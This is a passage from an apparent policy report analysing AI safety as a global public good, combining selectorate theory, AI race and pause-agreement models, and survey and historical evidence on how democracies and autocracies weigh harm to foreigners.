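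The judgement about Kyoto is open to dispute. *Climate Change and U.S. Interests* (2009) argues that a fuller count of the damage would justify American action on climate change too. By its estimate, the United States would be better off paying the full cost of mitigation alone than letting the world carry on as before, even if some countries did not cooperate. The case is stronger if Europe and perhaps other rich countries pay part of the cost. If that is right, the United States misjudged its own interests, as well as disregarding foreigners, when it failed to act.

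### When one effort is enough

How far self-interest goes also depends on how countries' contributions combine. For some goods, a single successful effort serves everybody. One example would be a reliable way to prove that an AI system is safe, which any developer could use once someone had paid to discover it. If this method were worth 1 unit to every person in the world, a leader with 150 million supporters would pay for its discovery only if it cost less than 150 million units. Above that price, she could do more for her supporters by sharing out the money among them.

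| Cost of the project (million units) | Autocrat with 1.5 million supporters | Democratic leader with 150 million supporters | The world's 8,000 million people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would pay | Would pay | Would pay |
| 100 | Refuses | Would pay | Would pay |
| 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Would pay |
| 10,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Would refuse |

When the project costs 100 million units, the democracy funds it out of self-interest, and people abroad get everything they could want from the democracy even though it ignores them. If the cost rises to 1,000 million, the democracy doesn't fund the project and people abroad get nothing, although the project is worth eight times its cost to the world. Seven democracies of this size could fund it by splitting the bill, but none would do it alone.

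Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They suggest that a great power might set AI safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still make the rest of the world safer. They also warn that great powers acting separately could drive one another to race.

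### When the least careful country sets the level

For other goods, the weakest effort determines how safe everyone is. In the earlier contribution model, the democratic leader wants spending of $150 million and the autocrat wants $1.5 million. If the result depends on whichever country spends less, the democratic leader gains nothing by spending more than the autocrat's $1.5 million, so she matches him, even though her supporters want far more protection than his do. Doubling the size of her coalition would not change this.

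She could pay for the autocrat's precautions as well as her own. Each improvement would then cost her twice as much, so she would stop at 75 million dollars in each country instead of 150 million. With ten such autocracies, she would stop at about 14 million in each country. This is still much better than 1.5 million, but it works only if the other governments accept the money and spend it as agreed.

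Smallpox eradication worked in much this way. As long as the virus was spreading anywhere, a traveller could bring it back to a country that had got rid of it, so countries without smallpox had to keep guarding against it. Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones, because once the disease was gone they could stop vaccinating their own people. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and both the United States, a democracy, and the Soviet Union, an autocracy, found it worthwhile to support. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

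AI would be harder to deal with than smallpox was. Many governments with smallpox outbreaks lacked money and trained staff, which outsiders could provide, and the vaccine was known to work. A country with advanced AI may have plenty of money and still cut corners to stay ahead of a rival. Governments could also stop spending on smallpox prevention once the disease was eradicated, whereas AI developers will have to keep testing new systems for as long as they build them.

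### Sorting the AI safety goods

In the AI Impacts article *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Wulfsohn (2016) classes the technical problem of controlling advanced AI as a single best effort problem. He thinks governments would probably seriously try to solve it if they were not racing one another. Stopping leaders from keeping the benefits for their own country or allies depends instead on mutual restraint.

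Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work into three types. Their example of work that depends on a single best effort is developing new methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Shared standards for assessing safety depend on the combined efforts of many countries, since developers might otherwise move to places with looser rules.

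The table applies these categories to the safety goods from the start of the report. Neither source classifies safeguards or incident warnings, so those rows extend the sources' reasoning.

| Safety good | How contributions combine | How far self-interest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Single best effort | One large country may pay for it all, if the cost is below what its own supporters gain |
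| Shared standards for testing | Combined effort | Each country contributes something, but the total is too low |
| Testing and monitoring in every country with advanced AI | Weakest link | The least careful country limits the protection |
| Safeguards built into models | Mostly weakest link | A misuser can choose the least protected model that is capable enough |
| Incident warnings | Combined effort | Countries gain from warning others if they expect warnings in return |
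| Slower development | Mutual restraint | Each country may gain by carrying on while the others hold back |

Self-interest is therefore most likely to be enough for research, at least for the United States. The exception is research that a government keeps secret because it also makes AI more capable, since one country's work then no longer benefits everyone. Blomquist and colleagues find that technical alignment and reliability research are hard to separate from capabilities, while shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content are easier to separate.

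For testing and safeguards, the limit applies only to countries that can build or run dangerous systems, because a careless government without them can't do much harm. The least careful country with advanced AI could also be a democracy. In the model, autocrats prefer a lower level of safety because of coalition size, but a democratic leader who saw little danger might prefer even less.

### Where self-interest stops

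A large democracy acting in its own interest still does much less than would be best for the world. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would turn it down, but it would be worthwhile for a coalition of countries that split the cost.

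Even a little concern for foreigners would change that decision. The measure would prevent at least 5 million deaths on average, about 4.8 million of them outside the United States. If Americans valued each of those foreign lives at about $145,000, or 2% of the value they put on an American life, the measure would be worth its full cost. The gap between national and global interest is large in dollars, but voters who care even slightly about people abroad could close much of it for measures like this one.

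Governments may not do even what is in their own countries' interest. Shulman and Thornley conclude that, by its own standards, the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. If so, indifference to foreigners doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because Americans would also benefit from more spending.

One possible reason is that leaders don't believe in the danger. Clark's reasons for not valuing climate damage included uncertainty about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for federal limits on them. E&E News reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* that supporters heard beforehand that the legal case would rest on the limits of the agency's powers, not on science. But President Trump called climate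 change "a giant scam" at the announcement. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* reported that California and several environmental groups planned to challenge the repeal in court.

The repeal may do more harm than good even if only its effects on Americans count. The EPA estimated that ending the limits on vehicle emissions would save Americans money. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August 2026, estimates instead that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

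A leader can doubt the risk from AI and still have reason to reduce it. If she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that Ord is right, and otherwise sees no danger, she should act as if the risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate. Even then, 10 billion dollars of AI safety research would pay for itself by removing less than 2% of the risk from AI. A leader who is sure there is no danger has no reason to spend anything, however much she cares about her voters.

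## The case that rivalry matters more than the form of government

A democratic leader who believes AI is dangerous and wants to protect her voters may still refuse to slow down if that would let a rival take the lead. An autocrat in her position would face the same choice. On this view, a country's place in the race explains more about how it treats safety than the size of its leader's coalition does.

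### How a race differs from free-riding

A free-rider, like the smaller democracy in the earlier contribution model, leaves others to contribute but does not make anyone less safe, whereas a racer adds to the danger in order to win. In a race, a country that slows down also loses ground to its rival, on top of what it contributes.

Rivalry between countries can create what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make its rival less secure, the rival responds, and both end up worse off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing for the most advanced AI could lose the race, trigger a war or lose control of the technology. The race makes war more likely partly because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may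 overrate its chances.

They also doubt that both superpowers are racing yet. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If they are right, American efforts to win could start the race that American leaders think is already under way.

### A leader and a follower

The economist Li Gan modeled such a race in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country covers this distance in 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the second half takes only about three months.

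The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k·v)·e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe; h is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use; k is the danger of each step to a more capable system; v is the speed of progress; and S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause, k·v drops to zero and S keeps growing. One year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. If the leader were the only country developing AI, developing it at full speed would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe.

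The follower is six months behind and builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. The assumed lag is realistic, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered. It gains less from the leader's discoveries as it catches up, because it has fewer left to learn.

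For example, suppose the leader pauses when the follower is 60 units behind and gaining 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader's discoveries. Catching up takes about 12 months, not the six that the starting rate implies, because the follower gains less from the leader's discoveries as the gap narrows. When it is 30 units behind, they add only 4 units a month. The full model has the same catch-up time, and the leader's discoveries initially supply 81% of the follower's progress.

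### What a pause achieves

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month joint pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27%, and a pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. The leader's pause is nearly as effective because its systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without the follower overtaking it. A joint pause can last longer, and 24 months would lower the risk to 7%.

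These results assume that the danger from both countries ends once one of them reaches the final level, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's programme. If the other country continues its programme, most of the benefit disappears.

| Policy | Danger ends at the first arrival | Danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
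| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The follower causes most of the remaining risk in the right-hand column, because it knows less about safety. When Gan let the follower learn about safety as fast as the leader, the risk if the leader paused for 12 months fell from 94% to 62%. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore be in the leader's interest.

These inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the follower's lag come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range that goes down to 25%. The comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages, but it also depends heavily on when the danger ends.

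### Safety rules that raise global risk

A country can make its own AI development safer while making the world more dangerous. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly hazard reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% if the follower races. A rule that makes researchers work with older AI models has a similar effect, lowering the leader's risk to 68% and raising the global risk to 87%.

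Both rules cause most of their delay near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, so two countries have extremely capable systems and one of them has done much less safety work. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5% of its computing power into AI capabilities and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk is 41%.

The leader can also slow the follower down. If it halved the rate at which its discoveries spread, it could pause alone for about 15 months and reduce the risk to 18%. It could still publish safety research, but only research that doesn't also help the follower build more capable AI.

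### How long an agreement would last

Gan tests whether a joint pause would hold by assigning each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for strategic control, which the two share equally if neither gets ahead. He assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. He then subtracts 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. A country therefore gets more by advancing alone (0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2) than by taking part in a joint pause (0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5).

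| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both get a payoff of 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Monitoring can change this, because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme and leave the cheat with 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying, even though a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

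The agreement weakens with time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring the agreement needs. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring is worth it until month 18.9. Halving the cost moves that limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit comes at month 10.9.

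Closer rivals have less time to react. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the assumed cost no agreement would hold. Chinese progress in computing power would therefore make a deal harder to sustain even if American models stayed six months ahead.

A more dangerous race can also weaken an agreement. If the race carried the main scenario's 80% risk instead of the milder 40%, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from cheating. At the assumed cost, the agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable and before monitoring became too expensive.

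### The prize and the ignored harm

Racers go too fast partly because they want to win and partly because they ignore some of the harm they cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two reasons in a model of three competing AI companies. He asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard for a company to accept the delay. When this hazard is small, it is roughly the probability of catastrophe.

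| Reason to go faster | Reduction in hazard needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| Rewards come sooner | 0.0025 |
| The company ignores the two-thirds of the danger that falls on the others | 0.0050 |
| Arriving earlier improves its chance of the prize | 0.0750 |
| Total | 0.0825 |

Under a rule that bound all three companies and served their joint interest, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just 0.0025. The companies would then take 69 months instead of 18 to make the same progress, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%.

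The ignored harm resembles free-riding, while the prize makes this a race. The two forces multiply each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much incentive to speed up, so the table's 15-to-1 ratio overstates the prize's relative importance. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If the companies still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, it would fall to 33%. Gan attributes 65% of the excess risk to the prize, averaging over the order in which the two forces are removed. The prize's share is only 44% when he starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%.

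If countries behave like these companies, concern for people abroad would still matter a great deal in a race. The fall from 75% to 33% would correspond to a government fully counting the harm to foreigners while wanting to win as much as before. A government that also saw its rival's defeat as a loss would have little reason to race.

A government can impose a common rule on companies, but not on other countries. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, though a law could set one. In this model, when a single company slows down voluntarily, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

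### When greater danger leads to restraint

If racing becomes dangerous enough, stopping might be in each racer's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, but not before, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits.

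The outcome depends on how the disaster rate λ compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing from an even start.
- Between the two thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between the thresholds, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't, because the danger it avoids outweighs the progress it gives up.

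Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A democracy that funds safety research out of self-interest may therefore also make it easier for rivals to slow down together.

Secrecy has the opposite effect in the middle range, because a firm that hides its progress for long enough can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and both firms may race until disaster strikes if monitoring is very poor. With precise monitoring they always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

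The players in both models are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in that paper care only about lost profits, so a government that also counted lost lives would have more reason to pace.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states directly and reaches a similar conclusion. Each state can pause or race, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If they fear defeat more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and in others the leader pauses while the weaker state sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited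 room for a moratorium, but that it is growing as more people see the danger.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about rising danger. Suppose a country expects its rival to deploy a system with a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 100. If it deploys a similar system first, it faces the same expected loss of 20. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it deploys to gain the benefits of being first. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected loss would be 200 either way, and the country would still deploy.

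The disagreement is over whether one country's restraint reduces the danger. Tan considers a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the countries choose before the race starts and can cooperate if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. In Gan's two-country results, the answer depends on how long the danger lasts. A pause by the leader lowers the risk from 80% to 29% if the danger ends at the first arrival, but only from 99% to 94% if it lasts until both arrive. In the second case, the leader is close to the hopeless position that Tan describes.

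### Whether coalition size still matters in a race

None of these models accounts for the form of government. They treat each country or firm as a single player with fixed values, so they show that a race can arise without any difference between democracies and autocracies, but not that such a difference would have no effect. In the two-country model, coalition size could matter by changing how much a government values survival and strategic control.

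Selectorate theory suggests two ways this could happen. A national lead in AI may bring security and economic growth to every citizen, so a leader with millions of supporters has the same reason to pursue it as to build flood defences. But a catastrophe would also harm every citizen, so she has a similar reason to avoid one. The next table applies Gan's formulas to different values, assuming both countries share them and nothing else changes.

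| Value of survival | Value of control | How long the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18.9 months |
| 1 | 6 | About 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | About 31 months |
| 2 | 8 | About 19 months |

If a large coalition mainly makes a leader value national advantage, as in the second row, democracies can be expected to spend more public money on AI capabilities than comparable autocracies, speed up when a rival gets closer, and abandon agreements more quickly. If it mainly makes her fear catastrophe, as in the third row, democracies can be expected to slow down first after a serious accident and accept more intrusive inspections.

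If it does both equally, as in the last row, the agreement lasts about as long as before. This would explain why coalition size might affect research spending much more than pacing. A leader who funds safety research gives up private rewards for a public good, but one who slows down gives up one public good, national advantage, for another. A larger coalition makes both public goods more valuable to her, so it need not make her more willing to slow down.

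An autocrat could be more tempted to race if he can share the profits among a small group of supporters. If winning brought in 150 billion dollars, an autocrat with 1.5 million supporters could give each of them 100,000 dollars, while a democracy with 150 million voters could give each only 1,000. Each supporter would therefore have much more to gain than each voter, although both would lose their lives in a catastrophe.

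One country's values may not be enough to change the outcome. If only the leading country adopted the values in any of the last three rows, the agreement would still end at month 18.9, because the follower's temptation to cheat sets the limit. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to react if the leader cheats. It still supports the rivalry view, since a leading democracy with very cautious voters could not make the agreement last longer just by being cautious, though it could by making monitoring cheaper.

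Democracies' reputation for keeping promises may also be weaker when the promise is to an adversary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking such a promise, particularly if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. A rival also has to allow for changes of government, like those that took the United States in and out of the Paris Agreement.

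Comparing the United States with China is a weak test of these claims because the democracy is also the country that is ahead, so a difference in their behaviour could come from either their governments or their positions. A better test would follow each country as the gap between them changes. If rivalry matters most, both should become less willing to slow down as the gap narrows, whatever their leaders need to do to stay in office.

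## How much voters and governments in democracies value people abroad

According to selectorate theory, a democratic leader has a reason to protect foreigners if her supporters want her to. In an earlier example, a trillion-dollar measure against global catastrophe became worthwhile for the United States once Americans valued a foreign life at 2% of an American one. Surveys suggest that most people care about foreigners at least that much when a policy requires little sacrifice from them. But an experiment about war suggests that many people care less than that when soldiers from their own country would die in the foreigners' place.

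### Foreign civilians and American soldiers

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either fight on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

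About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill 2 million. The difference was not statistically significant. Close to 60% in both groups said they would approve if the president ordered it. When conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people, about two-thirds preferred the strike.

With 2 million deaths, the bomb kills 100 Iranians for every American it saves. Anyone weighing only lives would reject it if they valued an Iranian civilian's life at more than 1% of an American soldier's, but about half the respondents didn't reject it. Support was hardly any higher with 100,000 deaths, when the ratio is only five to one. Many respondents were probably not weighing lives against each other, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much they value a foreign life.

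It also describes an enemy population in a war that the enemy started. Some respondents seem to have wanted retribution, since those who favoured the death penalty were more likely to favour using the bomb. People in Brazil or Kenya who might die in an AI catastrophe have done nothing to Americans, so voters may well value their lives more highly than those of an enemy population. The results are most relevant to an AI race with a hostile country, where voters might accept great risk to the rival's population.

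Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* and found substantial support for nuclear strikes there too. All these countries are democracies, so the experiments do not show whether people in autocracies care more or less about foreign civilians.

### Vaccines, climate and redistribution

People are much more generous when the foreigners are not enemies. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* (Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 6,000 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Respondents chose which person in each of several imaginary pairs should get a vaccine first. The people differed in age, job, risk of dying and whether they lived in the respondent's own country or a poor one.

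In all six countries, respondents gave priority to people at high risk, wherever they lived. Between two otherwise identical candidates, French, Italian, Spanish and Swedish respondents tended to choose the one in the poor country, while Germans tended to choose the German. In an earlier survey, Clarke, Roope and colleagues (2021) asked people in seven rich countries about national vaccine supplies instead of individual patients. About half wanted their country to donate some.

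In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. 69% said yes, and 89% wanted their government to do more. One household's contribution makes almost no difference to its own climate, so nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Respondents underestimated their compatriots' willingness to contribute, guessing on average that only 43% would. A leader who shares this misperception may do less for the climate than her voters want.

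Willingness to contribute was lower in rich countries than in poor ones, and just under half of Americans said they would contribute. Many of the poor countries are not democracies, so the survey isn't evidence that voters in democracies are unusually generous. Public generosity still matters more in a democracy, because an autocrat can ignore citizens whose support he doesn't need.

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked about larger sacrifices in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*. Among 40,680 people in 20 countries, majorities supported global climate policies and a tax on the very rich that would help pay for development in poor countries. The researchers then described a more demanding plan to 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. It would cap carbon emissions worldwide, sell permits to emit, and use the money to pay every adult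 in the world about $30 a month. They told respondents what the plan would cost, which for a typical American was about $85 a month. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it.

### What people say and what they pay for

People pay nothing to support a policy in a survey, even when the question mentions a price. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they or similar people paid with real money. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real amount, and in some comparisons it was many times the real amount.

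Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment to check whether respondents were exaggerating their support for the climate plan to look good. Each respondent said only how many policies on a list they supported, and only some of the lists included the plan. If people had been pretending to support the plan, including it would have raised the average count by less than the direct question implied. Fabre and colleagues found no sign of this.

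Voters may sincerely support helping people abroad but care more about other issues when they vote. Suppose 75% of voters favour a plan that helps people abroad, but only 2% would switch parties to get it, while 5% would switch to avoid paying for it. A leader who adopts the plan would lose a net 3% of the vote, even though most voters favour it.

In a June 2021 referendum, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and introduced one on flights. Two years later, 59.1% approved a climate law that set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and relied on subsidies instead of new taxes. The subsidies also cost taxpayers money, but less visibly. This suggests that voters would accept public spending on AI safety research more readily than a slowdown in AI development that raised prices or eliminated jobs.

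### Vaccine sharing

The pandemic tested how governments behave when protecting foreigners means making their own citizens wait. So and Woo (2020), in *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*, counted 7.48 billion doses that governments had reserved by mid-November 2020. Rich countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of them. By the end of 2021, many rich countries were giving third doses, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first.

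Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that about 600,000 lives would have been saved if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimate from a model that sharing COVID-19 vaccine doses between countries according to need would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or up to 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer.

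A government that sent vaccines abroad had to expose its own people to more infection or keep those restrictions in place for longer, and voters would have noticed either. Even in Italy, where respondents in the vaccine survey favoured the candidate from the poor country, the government blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia in March 2021, when Italy's vaccination programme was short of supplies. The case does not contradict the survey, because Australia is rich and had few infections, but it shows how little supply there was to spare for anyone abroad.

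Autocracies did better than democracies on some measures of sharing Covid-19 vaccines and worse on others. China exported well over a billion doses, and in the first half of 2021 it supplied far more abroad than the United States did. But it sold most of them, and it could spare them partly because its strict controls kept infections low at home. Russia also mainly sold its vaccine, and many deliveries were late. The United States sent almost nothing abroad at first, except for lending Mexico and Canada 4 million doses of a vaccine that its own regulator had not authorised. By the end of 2022 it had donated more than 600 million doses, more than any other country.

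India exported more than 60 million Covid-19 vaccine doses, then largely stopped in the spring of 2021, when infections surged at home. The United States and India therefore helped other countries mainly when doing so didn't make their own citizens wait. Measured by lives lost, that is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that democracies stopped being more generous than autocracies, because the autocracies mostly charged for their doses.

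AI could create similar shortages. After a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, a democracy might have too few specialists to help both its own hospitals and those abroad, and the vaccine record suggests that it would help its own first. It could, however, publish safety research without taking anything from its own citizens.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid is a simpler case because most citizens would hardly notice the money. In March 2025 the US government said it was cancelling 83% of the programmes at USAID, its main aid agency, which closed that July. Britain said it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. Germany, France and other donors also cut aid. In June 2025 the OECD projected that its members' aid would fall by between 9% and 17% that year, after a 9% fall in 2024.

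Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, project that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, about 4.5 million of them among children under five. They base this on how death rates have varied with USAID funding. The true number could be much lower if other donors or the recipient governments replace some of the money.

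If the projection is roughly right, the aid saved foreign lives very cheaply. USAID spent about $40 billion a year, or $240 billion over six years, which is around $17,000 for each death prevented. That is about a quarter of 1% of the $7 million value of an American life used in the cautious calculation of catastrophe risk. Voters who knew these figures and valued foreigners even 1% as much as their compatriots should have wanted to keep the programme.

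Most voters don't know how much their governments spend on foreign aid. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, Americans guessed on average that aid took up 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1%. Nearly six in ten said the country spent too much on aid, but only about a third still thought so after hearing the true figure. Weak support for aid may therefore come as much from ignorance as from indifference. Voters may well be just as badly informed about what their governments spend on AI safety.

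The size of the winning coalition in the United States and Britain did not change in 2025, so it can't explain why they cut aid then. In the United States, a new president with different priorities took office. Britain's Labour government had promised to restore aid to 0.7% of national income when finances allowed, but cut it because of the threat from Russia. This fits the view that rivalry matters more than the form of government. Some of the lost aid had been buying policy concessions, as in the aid-for-policy model, so not all of the cuts represent a loss of generosity.

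Few autocracies had aid programmes large enough to cut on this scale. By most estimates, China spends several billion dollars a year on aid, a much smaller share of its national income than the 0.3% Britain will spend after its cuts. In May 2025, after the United States announced it was leaving the World Health Organization, China pledged the organisation $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. The United States had been giving more than $600 million a year.

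Overall, democracies still give more foreign aid than autocracies do, although their lead has shrunk. One exception is the United Arab Emirates, which gave more than 1% of its national income in 2013 and 2014. That was a larger share than almost any democracy gave, but much of it went to Egypt's new military-backed government.

### Pollution upstream of a border

Rivers allow a closer comparison of how governments treat people at home and abroad. Sewage released into a river harms people downstream, who are mostly foreigners if the release is just before a border. Sigman (2002), in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, used United Nations monitoring data to test whether countries allow more pollution there. The main measure was biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with sewage and other organic waste. Outside the European Union, it was about 40% higher at monitoring stations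 just upstream of a border than at similar stations elsewhere.

Sigman did not find the same pattern between members of the European Union. They were all democracies, but they also shared environmental laws, a court and a great deal of trade, and any of these could explain the difference. Bernauer and Kuhn (2010) tried to separate such influences in *Is there an environmental version of the Kantian peace?*. The Kantian peace is the theory that democracy, trade and membership of international organisations make war less likely. Bernauer and Kuhn tested whether the same three factors also stop European countries from polluting each other's rivers, and found only partial support.

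Studies within single countries suggest that elected and unelected officials respond to borders in much the same way. Brazil, a democracy, often redraws its county boundaries, which allowed Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) to compare the same stretch of river at different distances from a border. Pollution rose by 2.3% for every kilometre closer the river came to where it left the county, and much faster in the last five kilometres. In China, Cai, Chen and Gong (2016) found up to 20% more water-polluting activity in the county furthest downstream in each province than in otherwise similar counties.

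The two figures measure different things, so they cannot show which country treats downstream neighbours worse. But Brazilian mayors, who answer to voters, and Chinese provincial officials, who answer to Beijing, both allow more pollution when it harms people outside their jurisdiction. The people harmed were fellow citizens, which suggests that leaders can give less weight to people they aren't responsible for even when they share a nationality.

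River pollution is the best evidence here that democracies discount harm to outsiders, and it gives little sign that autocracies do so less. To test whether democracies' advantage shrinks at the border, a study would have to compare how much cleaner their rivers are than those of autocracies, both in the interior and at the border.

### Safety or winning the AI race

American voters are worried about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with 1,005 to 2,140 respondents.

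| Poll (2026) | Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
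| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Wording explains some of the spread. The Quinnipiac question proposed a pause "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and reasonable, while the CBS question gave no reason for slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

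None of the questions in the table mentions a rival country. The AP-NORC survey, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, included a separate question about what the government's priorities should be. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

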